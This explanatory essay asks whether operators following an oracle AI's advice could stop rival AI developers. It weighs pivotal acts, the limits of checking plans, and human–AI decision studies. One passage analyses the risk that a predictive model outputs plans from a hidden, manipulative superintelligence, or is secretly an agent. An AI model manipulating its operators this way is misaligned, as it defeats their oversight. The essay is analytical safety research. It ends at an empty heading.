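# Whether people acting on an oracle's advice could stop rival AI developers

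## The proposal to ask an oracle how to stop other developers, and the objection to it

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. An agent is one that has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Most scenarios in which people lose control of AI involve agents, so some researchers propose building very capable oracles instead. The standard objection is that even a safe oracle doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous agent. One reply is that people could ask the oracle how to stop the others, and then carry out its answer.

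Whether the proposal could work depends on both the oracle and the people acting on its advice. Governments, companies or armies would have to act quickly, perhaps secretly, and with enough force to stop developers who want to carry on.

### Oracles, agents and Scientist AI

One current design for such a system is Scientist AI, the project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded. In *The Scientist AI*, project researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three components.

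Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some states of the world to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred states. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns accurate probabilities does not, though one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. A language model that only predicts text has no goals in this sense, but developers can easily give it some by training it further with rewards or by building software around it. Intelligence, the third component, covers learning, memory and reasoning.

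All three come in degrees, and an entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent and yet has no affordances at all. An oracle is not quite in that position. As the same paper points out, even a system inside a sealed computer has some affordances, because it interacts with its human operators. How many it has in practice depends on what those operators do with its answers. (Whether the operators and the oracle together amount to an agent is a further question.)

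LawZero wants Scientist AI to have high intelligence and very little of the other two components. Its generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and its estimator assigns probabilities to them and filters them. During training, the estimator receives no feedback about its answers' effects on the world, so the training cannot reward it for steering events. Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses: a tool for scientific research, a guardrail that checks the proposed actions of AI agents and blocks harmful ones, and a research aid for building more intelligent AI safely.

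None of these uses stops a rival developer, meaning any company, state or group that could build a dangerous agent while the oracle's owners hold back. A guardrail protects against an agent only if somebody installs it on that agent. Bengio and colleagues are aware of the competitive pressure. They hold that only global coordination can end the race, and they hope that countries will agree to rules more readily once they can get many of AI's benefits without building agents. That may be right, but it depends on what rivals choose to do.

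Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of Scientist AI should refuse questions about the behaviour of agents and questions whose answers would probably cause serious harm. A request for the best way to stop other companies and states from building AI plausibly falls into both categories. The people asking would therefore need privileged access, which only the system's owners and whichever government has authority over them would have.

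### The objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, gave the objection its best-known form in 2022. Because the chips that train AI are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps improving, he expects that once the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so within two years. Even if all the large developers held back together, he argues, smaller ones would gain the same ability later with less computing power. Restraint would therefore only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole world.

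Having a safe system is therefore not enough. Yudkowsky says that a sponge is safe, but owning one does not stop a competitor who is six months behind. He concludes that whoever first has powerful AI must use it for a pivotal act, a single action that prevents others from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is using self-replicating nanomachines to destroy every GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act requires. He adds that every real candidate he knows of would currently be politically unacceptable.

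Yudkowsky uses the term "weak pivotal act" for a milder deed that would still stop rival developers but would need only an AI too weak to be dangerous, and he says that none exists. If people could stop all their rivals with the abilities they already have, they could do it today without waiting for AI. Otherwise, they need a system that can work out what they could not, against opponents roughly as capable as themselves, and such a system would be too capable for weakness to make it safe.

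This is a good argument against modest proposals, such as using chatbots to improve public debate, but it is less complete against the proposal to use an oracle, for two reasons.

The safety of LawZero's Scientist AI would come from its lack of goals and its narrow affordances, not from weakness. Its designers can therefore grant that a pivotal act takes enormous intelligence and still deny that it takes an agent. Yudkowsky disagrees with this as well. He thinks the danger lies in the search for plans that succeed, and that a system that produces such plans needs only a trivial addition to start executing them. The claim about weak acts does not settle whether anyone can have the planning without the danger.

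The argument also treats "people cannot do this now" as a single condition. People may not know how to do something, or they may know how but lack the authority, the money, the nerve or one another's agreement. A government that wanted to close every large data centre on its own territory would not need a superintelligence to tell it how. An oracle supplies knowledge, so it is most useful where people lack knowledge. It could also help with the other obstacles, for instance by drafting a treaty that more states would sign, but a legislature would still have to ratify the treaty and somebody would have to enforce it.

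### The reply

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised a version of the idea in a long published exchange with Yudkowsky. He described a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for others to carry out. People could use such a system to try to stop rival developers in two ways. They could choose a method themselves and ask only for the technical part, such as the design of a machine that disables GPUs. Or they could ask how best to keep everyone else from building AI agents, and then follow the answer.

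People who ask the open question don't need any prior idea of what would work. The oracle might recommend sabotage, a purchase, a law, a treaty, or an approach nobody has thought of. But they also leave more of the decision to the oracle, which now chooses the method as well as the details.

The operators are the people and institutions who question the oracle and carry out its advice. In principle, they can read its plan, ask for alternatives and reject every plan it offers. Yudkowsky thinks this right to refuse is of little use, because people could not check any plan strong enough to be decisive.

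Even if the oracle is honest and its plan is correct, the operators might be too slow to carry it out. The plan might leak, or require force they do not have. They might misunderstand a step, or some of them might refuse to take it. A better oracle can remove these limits on execution only to the extent that good advice can. Yudkowsky says little about them in his argument, because the AI in his examples carries out the task itself.

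### What one developer's restraint buys

A careful developer might need such a plan because it probably can't gain enough time just by holding back. If the leading developer stops and nobody else changes course, the first dangerous system arrives when the runner-up builds it, so the delay is at most the length of the leader's lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

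Anthropic provided a test of partial restraint in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the decision; the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called a delay of this length very substantial in so close a race.

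The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic continued its research during the delay.

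Rules that slow the research itself work better in the same forecasting model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one, if Anthropic kept it up, by about two weeks. For superintelligence, a later milestone, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a delay of about four months from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day one. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both analyses use the same forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide.

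These figures concern slower development, not a complete halt by one company. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks critics dismiss a halt too quickly. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts training again if nobody follows. Such a pause could gain more time than the company's lead, since most of its value would come from rivals deciding to pause too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also relies on companies setting an example, arguing that responsible practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them. But Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

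Setting an example works on developers who are willing to follow it. The objection concerns developers who are not, and the operators would need another way to stop them.

### The time condition

Any plan to stop rivals has to fit into the window, the time between getting useful advice and the moment a rival has a dangerous system. Five things have to happen in that time. The operators have to ask, which includes the follow-up questions; check the answer; obtain authority to act on it; prepare the people, money and equipment; and carry the plan out. If *W* is the window, the condition is

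*ask* + *check* + *authorise* + *prepare* + *carry out* < *W*

The usual reference point for the length of the window, *W*, is Yudkowsky's estimate of three months to two years. This is his best case for how long only a few developers would have human-level AI that they could scale up to a dangerous level. The window may not start when that period does. If an oracle gave good strategic advice well before anyone could build a dangerous agent, its operators would have longer. But if agents learn faster and earn more than systems that only answer questions, as some argue, a rival's agent could become dangerous before the oracle was useful, and there would be no window.

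The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how the condition works.

| Stage | Careful schedule (weeks) | Rushed schedule (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 1 |
| Check | 6 | 1 |
| Authorise | 4 | 1 |
| Prepare | 20 | 6 |
| Carry out | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 12 |

Two years, or about 104 weeks, would leave time for the careful schedule and for a second attempt if the first failed, but not for a third, which would end in week 108. Three months is only about 13 weeks, 23 fewer than the careful schedule needs. Cutting out the checks and the authorisation would shorten the schedule to 26 weeks, still twice the time available. Preparing while the checks and the authorisation were under way would save the same amount of time, but it would mean telling more people about the plan before anyone had approved it.

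The rushed schedule meets the shorter deadline with a week to spare. Most of the time saved comes from shortening preparation, which suggests that operators who expected a short window would have to assemble people and equipment before they knew what the oracle would recommend. Most of the rest comes from cutting checking from six weeks to one. With so little time to check, the operators are close to doing whatever the oracle tells them, and one serious follow-up question could use up the spare week.

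*W* can also change. A rival who hears of the plan may hurry, which shortens the window, or may move equipment out of reach, which lengthens the preparation.

The operators have to finish in time, and the effect has to last. If they set their rivals back by a period *D*, the dangerous system arrives at about *W* + *D* instead of *W*. *D* has to be long enough to achieve the purpose of the delay, such as finding out how to build agents safely or negotiating a lasting agreement. People who favour slowing down disagree widely about how long that is. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary.

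The difference matters a good deal for the oracle proposal. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that one successful operation delays the rivals by a year. On Amodei's view, that might be enough. If the world needs five years, the operators must succeed five times in a row against rivals who learn from each attempt to hide their work and spread it over more sites.

### Five measures

No one has yet asked a superhuman oracle how to stop a rival, but people have followed plans they did not devise, acted on machines' recommendations, and tried to hold back other countries' weapons programmes and AI developers. Five measures can be used to compare these cases with what the proposal requires.

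Speed is the time from the advice, or from the decision to act, until the action takes effect. It matters only relative to the time the rival needed to finish.

Secrecy depends on who learned of the plan before it took effect and what they did about it. Some plans, such as a public law or a treaty, don't need secrecy, but sabotage usually fails once the target knows of it.

Force covers every means of making an unwilling developer stop, including legal orders, control over supplies, cyberattacks and bombs. A pivotal act has to stop every developer who could build the dangerous system, at home and abroad, so it fails if it stops only four out of five. This standard is unusually high, and harder to meet than the one a state faces when it sets out to disable a single enemy's programme.

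Duration is how long the effect lasted, which can be measured by how long the target took to return to its earlier position. These estimates often come from the people who ordered the operation, who have reasons to overstate them.

The last measure is who made the decisions. Whoever chose the aim may not have chosen the method, target and timing, and a machine may have made any of these choices. Formal approval is poor evidence of who decided, because an officer who has twenty seconds to accept or reject each of a machine's recommendations, and accepts nearly all of them, is deciding very little.

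## A plan written in advance: the chess example

People can follow an oracle's plan only if the oracle can write one down. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that any system could do so for a task like stopping rival developers. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, he gave the example of chess. An oracle can't list all the moves that will win a game before it starts, because each move depends on the opponent's last reply and there are too many possible sequences of replies to write out. A chess program can win because it runs again at every turn, so it only has to consider positions that could still arise.

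Soares thinks many large problems are like this. To write out a research programme in full, biologists would need an instruction for every possible result of every experiment, including results that would make them rethink the subject. The instruction "do the experiment, then work out what it means" is much shorter, but it requires somebody or something, which Soares calls a reasoner, to do the working out while the plan is under way.

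### What an oracle can return

According to Soares, an oracle that receives a request of this kind can respond in four ways:

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It returns a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time.
- It asks for a constant supply of observations, and returns one small action at a time that people probably can't interpret.

An oracle that finds no plan or runs out of resources is useless. If the plan runs a reasoner, the operators have to make sure the reasoner is safe, which is the problem they built an oracle to avoid. If the oracle picks each action as the observations come in, they have to align the oracle itself, and calling it an oracle only gives them false comfort.

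Soares has an AI in mind as the reasoner, but people could also do the reasoning. A plan could be for experienced diplomats to open a negotiation, find out what the other side fears and use their judgement from there. The oracle proposal relies on plans of this sort, which don't require anyone to invent a new mind. But in situations the plan doesn't cover, the decisions are only as good as the people making them, and their rivals are about as capable as they are.

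Soares doesn't think every hard task requires a reasoner. For example, enough high-speed trial and error might cure cancer. But he doesn't know of any pivotal act that looks that easy.

### The arithmetic of a long plan

How often the game departs from the plan depends on how predictable the opponent is and how long the plan is. If an oracle predicts each reply correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it predicts all *n* replies correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a line of 40 moves, each 98% predictable, goes as planned only about 45% of the time.

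| Chance of predicting each reply | 5 replies | 10 replies | 40 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 57.1% | 6% | 0.4% | about 1 in 5 billion |

The last row uses a measured figure. Maia is a series of models that predict the moves people actually play, which are often not the best ones. *Chessformer* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of positions from real games in which the model picks the move the player made. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports just over 52% for the original Maia, and *Amadeus* (2026) gives 57.1% for Maia-3. The tests were not identical, but six years of work seem to have added only a few percentage points. According to *Maia-2* (2024), accuracy can't approach 100% because even the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

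This average covers ordinary positions, and an oracle would do better by steering the game towards positions with only one sensible reply. The same LessWrong participant tried this using opening statistics, with Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, as the opponent. Some of the figures came from Carlsen's own games and the rest from games in general. The six replies were 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85% predictable, so all six predictions would be right about 20% of the time. The planned moves also led to a roughly level position, perhaps slightly better for Carlsen.

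The oracle could prepare for several replies at each turn, but the plan then grows very quickly. The participant assumed that a beginner could memorise 1,000 moves. If the plan covers two replies at every turn, it runs out at about the tenth move, and a typical game lasts about 30 moves.

These figures hold only if the opponent suspects nothing. If Carlsen suspects that he is playing against a prepared book, he can choose a move he normally plays 1% of the time. Replacing a single 98% reply with this one cuts the chance that the 40-move line holds from 45% to less than half of one per cent. The unusual move may be slightly worse, but he should still beat a beginner who no longer has any instructions. A rival developer could likewise upset a plan without knowing what it contained, perhaps by moving a training run abroad or changing suppliers. Secrecy therefore keeps the rival predictable as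 well as preventing a direct defence.

Chess probably makes the oracle's task look harder than it is. A chess player sees every move and can respond to it, whereas a developer might not notice sabotage until it was complete. Chess players also start with equal forces, while a government that wants to close a data centre on its own territory has courts, police and control of the electricity supply. With that advantage, a plan might need only five steps that depend on the other side. If each step had a 90% chance of going as planned, the whole plan would go as planned 59% of the time.

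Having to stop every rival makes the task even harder. If a plan has a 90% chance of working against each of five developers, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 59% chance of stopping all five.

### Consulting the oracle again

Operators who can go back to the oracle after each step don't need to predict the whole sequence. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured how much a few consultations help in chess. Both players were copies of the chess program Stockfish, set to the strength of a person just past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy, stronger than the world champion, could give White a limited number of moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each average score came from a million games.

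Without help, White scored 0.51. One well-timed move from the helper raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. When the helper stepped in at random moments instead, one move raised the score to 0.512, and five raised it to at most 0.585.

So the timing of the advice mattered far more than the amount. To get the timing right, the helper watched the entire game and, at each turn, compared the gain from stepping in with the expected gain from waiting. The weak player didn't have to know when it was in trouble. Operators who consult an oracle only when they feel the need would probably do better than random, but they would miss moments whose importance they didn't recognise. An oracle that was to catch those moments would need a continuous supply of information about the rival. (The test also leaves out human failings, since a chess program plays the move it receives at once and without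 mistakes.)

Each consultation also uses up part of the window. In the invented schedules used earlier for the time condition, asking, checking and authorising take twelve weeks when the operators are careful and three when they rush. A two-year window has room for the original plan and five more careful rounds, if those rounds need no new preparation, but a three-month window doesn't have room for even one more rushed round. Each round also needs new intelligence about the rival, and more people have to gather and handle it, which raises the risk of a leak.

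The operators could save time by approving whatever the oracle recommends next. But a speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that only a trivial loop separates a tool from an agent, and operators who approve everything may just be part of that loop.

### Rules of thumb and better books

Several people in the discussion replied that a plan doesn't have to list every move. One thought that a talented coach could write instructions for beating him at least once, and that an oracle might find habits in an expert's play that nobody had noticed. Others pointed to principles that apply in many positions, such as capturing towards the centre of the board and not advancing the pawns in front of the king.

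Principles like these are of limited help because the player still has to apply them. A beginner can't follow the advice to capture towards the centre without noticing that a capture is possible, and when two principles conflict, knowing which matters more takes practice. The person who proposed the principles doubted that a list he wrote in a day would let a beginner beat even a modest club player.

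A more ambitious version of the reply is that an oracle could write a far better textbook than any person has. Chess players think with concepts like pressure and development, and a player who lacks one keeps getting into the same kind of trouble. Perhaps an ideal book would introduce a hundred new concepts, each easy to remember, and a reader who knew them could beat opponents who had practiced much more.

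There is some evidence that people can learn new concepts from a machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games. They kept only concepts that a second AI could learn and that added something missing from human play, then turned these into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves the concepts called for.

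This supports the idea that an oracle could improve its operators' judgement as well as give them instructions. But these students were among the best players in the world, they solved puzzles instead of playing opponents, and the researchers had already discarded any concept that was hard to teach. The result is therefore better evidence for operators who are already experts in the relevant field, such as cyberattack, export control or diplomacy. They would also need time to study, which would lengthen the preparation.

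Both sides of the LessWrong discussion made concessions. Soares accepted that an oracle might be able to compress a chess plan without including a full reasoner. He said his main point was that producing only plans doesn't make an AI safe, because people still have to ask what kind of thinking a plan contains and why carrying it out would end well. The main defender of the prepared book dropped the idea of forced sequences of moves and agreed that even a perfect textbook wouldn't let a beginner beat Carlsen.

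### Whether people could check the plan

Even if the oracle produces a complete plan, the operators have to decide whether to trust it, and Yudkowsky argues that they can't decide this by checking it. If the plan achieves something people couldn't have achieved alone, it works because the AI knew something they didn't, so they don't know enough to work out all its results. He says people could foresee all the effects of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. In his view, a decisive plan that people could make safe by checking it would be a weak pivotal act, and no such acts exist.

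Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated Yudkowsky for years, calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea that she would never have had, and testing a new chip is much easier than building one.

Christiano's examples show that people can sometimes tell whether an idea works even if they couldn't have thought of it. But it may not be a coincidence that the familiar examples favour him. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the intuition that checking is easier than generating to NP, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are, roughly, easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than generating. For example, it is easy to write a computer program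 that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

Christiano answers that if somebody gives him a program he can't judge, he can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Operators could do the same with an oracle's plans, though this would limit them to plans they can understand. Yudkowsky and Christiano in effect disagree about whether any of those plans would be strong enough.

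The operators could also get help from a second model. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes using one to point out possible bugs in code, since a person can confirm a bug more easily than find one. This works well for the flaws the second model finds, but it can't establish that none are left. Mathematicians accepted a false proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years, and its author wasn't even trying to deceive them. Deception would make checking much harder, so the amount of checking the operators need depends heavily on whether the oracle is honest.

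The operators could check some parts of a plan to stop rival developers quickly, but could not test other parts in advance. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check, with a new diet, which takes a sentence to propose but would take years to test. For a plan against rivals, engineers could test in a laboratory whether a piece of software disables a certain chip, and lawyers could decide in days whether a statute permits an order. But nobody can test beforehand whether a rival will give up or rebuild in secret, and a small trial on the real target would reveal the plan.

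Even a test the plan passes may not measure what the operators want. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on AI agents that write code, describes every such test as a stand-in for what people intend. Operators who judged a plan by the number of large data centres it closed might approve one that only pushed the work into smaller sites.

There is no established figure for how long an institution would need before it authorised a plan it only partly understood. The answer may depend on how quickly checking removes flaws and how much risk each week of delay adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plan has a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, and that each week of checking halves the chance that a flaw remains. Each week also brings a 4% risk that the plan leaks or a rival finishes first. If the operators act at once, they succeed 70% of the time. Checking for two or three weeks raises this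 to 85%, but by six weeks it has fallen to 78%.

Now suppose the operators understand so little of the plan that each week of checking removes only a tenth of the remaining chance of a flaw. The first week raises their chance of success from 70% to 70.1%, and every further week lowers it.

If the operators can't understand a plan, they gain almost nothing by studying it for longer. They have to either rely on what they already know about the oracle or refuse the plan. The calculation treats acting on a bad plan as no worse than acting too late, but a failed attack on a nuclear-armed state could be much worse, so the operators have reason to refuse more often than the calculation suggests.

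Much of the useful checking could happen before there is a plan. *Asymmetry of verification* notes that people can make later checks cheaper by preparing answer keys and test cases in advance. The operators could build replicas of likely targets, settle who has the authority to approve what, and test the oracle for months on questions whose answers they will learn. (Good advice can still go to waste for reasons that have nothing to do with how hard it is to check, as trials in medicine have found.)

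### Predicting a success

Operators could also ask an oracle to predict how someone else would solve the problem. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined this use of predictive models, meaning very capable language models that only predict text. The user gives the model evidence of an imagined situation, such as news reports from a world that has agreed to work together on AI safety, and the model predicts what people there would write next. If the predicted text contains a solution, the user can copy it.

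Hubinger and colleagues discuss what could go wrong if the operators wanted a plan for a pivotal act and then carried it out. They list three sources of risk, which they take from earlier work by James Lucassen:

- The operators ask for too little, and another developer causes a catastrophe while they wait.
- The operators ask for too much, and the model predicts text by a manipulative superintelligence instead of by people.
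- The operators cause a catastrophe in some other way, for instance because the predictor is secretly an agent or because the predicted people's ideas are themselves dangerous.

If the operators ask outright for a plan that solves the whole problem, they are less likely to run out of time. But Hubinger and colleagues think this raises the risk of a manipulative answer so much that it probably isn't worth doing.

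*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen, 2022) explains the reason in terms of probability. Suppose the news reports describe humanity suddenly getting organised and doing excellent safety research. People may really have done this, or an AI may already have taken control and staged the events because it expected someone to read the research and build what it described. The less likely people are to succeed by themselves, the more plausible the second explanation becomes.

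Let *n* be the model's initial probability that the imagined world contains no hidden AI, and let *x* be the probability that people there would succeed unaided. Lucassen assumes that a hidden AI would be certain to produce the success that the operators ask for. The probability that the answer really comes from people is then

*nx* / (*nx* + 1 − *n*)

If *n* is 99% and the operators ask for a success that had a one in ten chance, the answer is genuine about 91% of the time. This falls to 50% for a success with a one in a hundred chance, and to 9% for one in a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the assumption about the hidden AI is pessimistic, since the AI couldn't always guess exactly what the operators would ask for.

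A large risk may still be worth taking if the alternative is to run out of time. In Lucassen's example, researchers expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect dangerous AI in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the researchers finish first only about 8% of the time. A prediction that saved them ten years would raise this to 50%, so using it would improve their chances even if the answer had an 80% chance of being manipulative.

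A commenter suggested that operators could reduce the risk by choosing at random among several requests, so that a hidden AI would have to guess which one to satisfy. Lucassen replied that this is no better than making one request that any of those outcomes would satisfy, which is already more probable than a specific outcome. The two agreed, though without a proof, that operators should make the least specific request that would still achieve their purpose. On this view, "a world in which nobody builds a dangerous agent" is a safer request than a particular treaty in a particular year, though it leaves the choice of method to the oracle.

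Short-term predictions may also be safer. Hubinger and colleagues think a model might be able to predict the next few days or a week without much influence from a future superintelligence, although they still consider this quite risky. Operators who kept to such predictions would have to consult the model repeatedly.

According to *the case for predictive models*, the work of Hubinger and colleagues was mostly well received, but few people discussed it and the ideas "largely failed to gain traction". A commenter there called the safety proposal extremely dubious.

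Lucassen's work is useful here mainly because it separates what a prediction can supply from what people have to do. He considers a plan with an easy step that has a 90% chance of success and a hard step that has a 10% chance. The operators can attempt each step themselves or ask the model to predict a world in which someone has completed it. His formulas give these chances of overall success.

| Approach | *n* = 50% | *n* = 90% | *n* = 99% |
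|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt both steps | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Predict the easy step, attempt the hard one | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Attempt the easy step, predict the hard one | 8% | 43% | 82% |
| Predict each step separately | 4% | 42% | 90% |
| Predict both steps together | 8% | 45% | 90% |

Predicting the hard step helps a lot when the model assigns a low probability to a hidden AI. If it assigns even odds, the operators do best by attempting everything themselves. Lucassen warns that a model with recent enough training data might already start below 50%.

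In the table, a step counts as complete once the model has returned a genuine account of it. That is reasonable if the hard step is a research problem, because the operators need only a written solution. It doesn't work if the hard step is getting five governments to sign a treaty or putting a rival's data centres out of action. Lucassen himself notes that the operators can bring back text from an imagined world, but not a political victory. He suggests that they might recover part of the value by asking for an instruction manual from people who had won one, but they would then have to follow it in a world where the opponents might respond differently.

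## People acting on AI advice in medicine and in war

An oracle's instructions for stopping rival AI developers would help only if people followed them correctly. No one has such instructions, but patients, doctors and soldiers already act on advice from machines. The medical evidence is more reliable because it comes from controlled trials with known right answers. Most people in those trials had plenty of time and were free to ignore the machine. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, officers acted on a machine's recommendations very quickly, but most of what the public knows about their decisions comes from journalists and unnamed officials.

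### Patients and chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a language model's medical knowledge people use in their decisions when they consult it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

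The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

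Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

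The transcripts show where the advice got lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model had given any useful advice, often because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. The first message was incomplete in 16 of them, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

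The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but participants included one in at most half that share of their final answers. Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. Random picks would have been correct about 34% of the time, and only 38.7% of the conditions participants listed at the end were correct. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

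Some of the fault lay with the models. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Ordinary tests did not predict any of this. Models sometimes scored over 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored under 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their scores on particular scenarios were also unrelated to real participants' scores. Operators testing an oracle in advance would therefore have to test it with the people who were going to use it.

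An oracle's operators would be specialists with a strong interest in the result, whereas these participants were paid £2.25 each to think about an imaginary illness. The models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge in a model and what its users do.

A better oracle could probably fix the first loss by asking for the missing facts, as a doctor does. The second is harder to fix. Developers could train a system to present its advice in whatever way makes people accept it, but they would have to reward the system according to how people respond, and LawZero withholds that kind of feedback from Scientist AI. Such a system would probably also be good at getting people to accept wrong answers.

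### Whether expertise helps

Doctors have also had trouble using AI advice. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnosis compared with ordinary reference works, although the model did well alone. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for chest X-rays, where radiologists with AI assistance did no better than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI.

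These results fit the pattern in the older research. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 of a standard deviation.

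The comparison sets a high standard, though. Suppose an AI scores 90 on some task, people score 60 and the two together score 80. Vaccaro and colleagues would count this as a loss, even though the people improved by 20 points. An oracle can't carry out its own plan, so its operators only need to do better than they would have without it, not match what it could have done alone. By that lower standard, the trial by Bean and colleagues is the more worrying of the two, because its participants did not improve at all.

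For the oracle proposal, the average matters less than how results varied with the task and with who was more accurate. Combinations of people and AI tended to do badly at making decisions, while MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' business school, reports more promising results for creative tasks. Combinations also did better when people were more accurate than the AI. When people were less accurate, giving them the last word usually made the results worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the study's example of spotting fake reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and adding a person to make the final decision lowered the score.

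Operators who approve or reject an oracle's plan are in the least favourable position on both counts, because they are making a decision and the oracle knows much more than they do. If the pattern holds, they might do better by drafting something with the oracle, such as the text of a treaty, than by judging a finished plan.

Newer work shows that the pattern doesn't always hold. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* describes a system that combined 40,762 sets of physicians' diagnoses with five language models' answers across 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups did better than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, this is because people and machines make different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancel out.

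In this study the researchers' system merged the two sets of answers, so no doctor had to read a model's suggestion and decide whether to believe it. That avoids the step at which Bean's participants lost so much. The method works when many people and several models can answer the same short question independently. Operators could use it for questions such as which of a rival's sites is doing the most important work. It wouldn't help much with a long plan that no person could have written, because there would be no human answers to merge with it. More people also have to know the question, which is a drawback if the plan has to stay secret.

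### Breast screening

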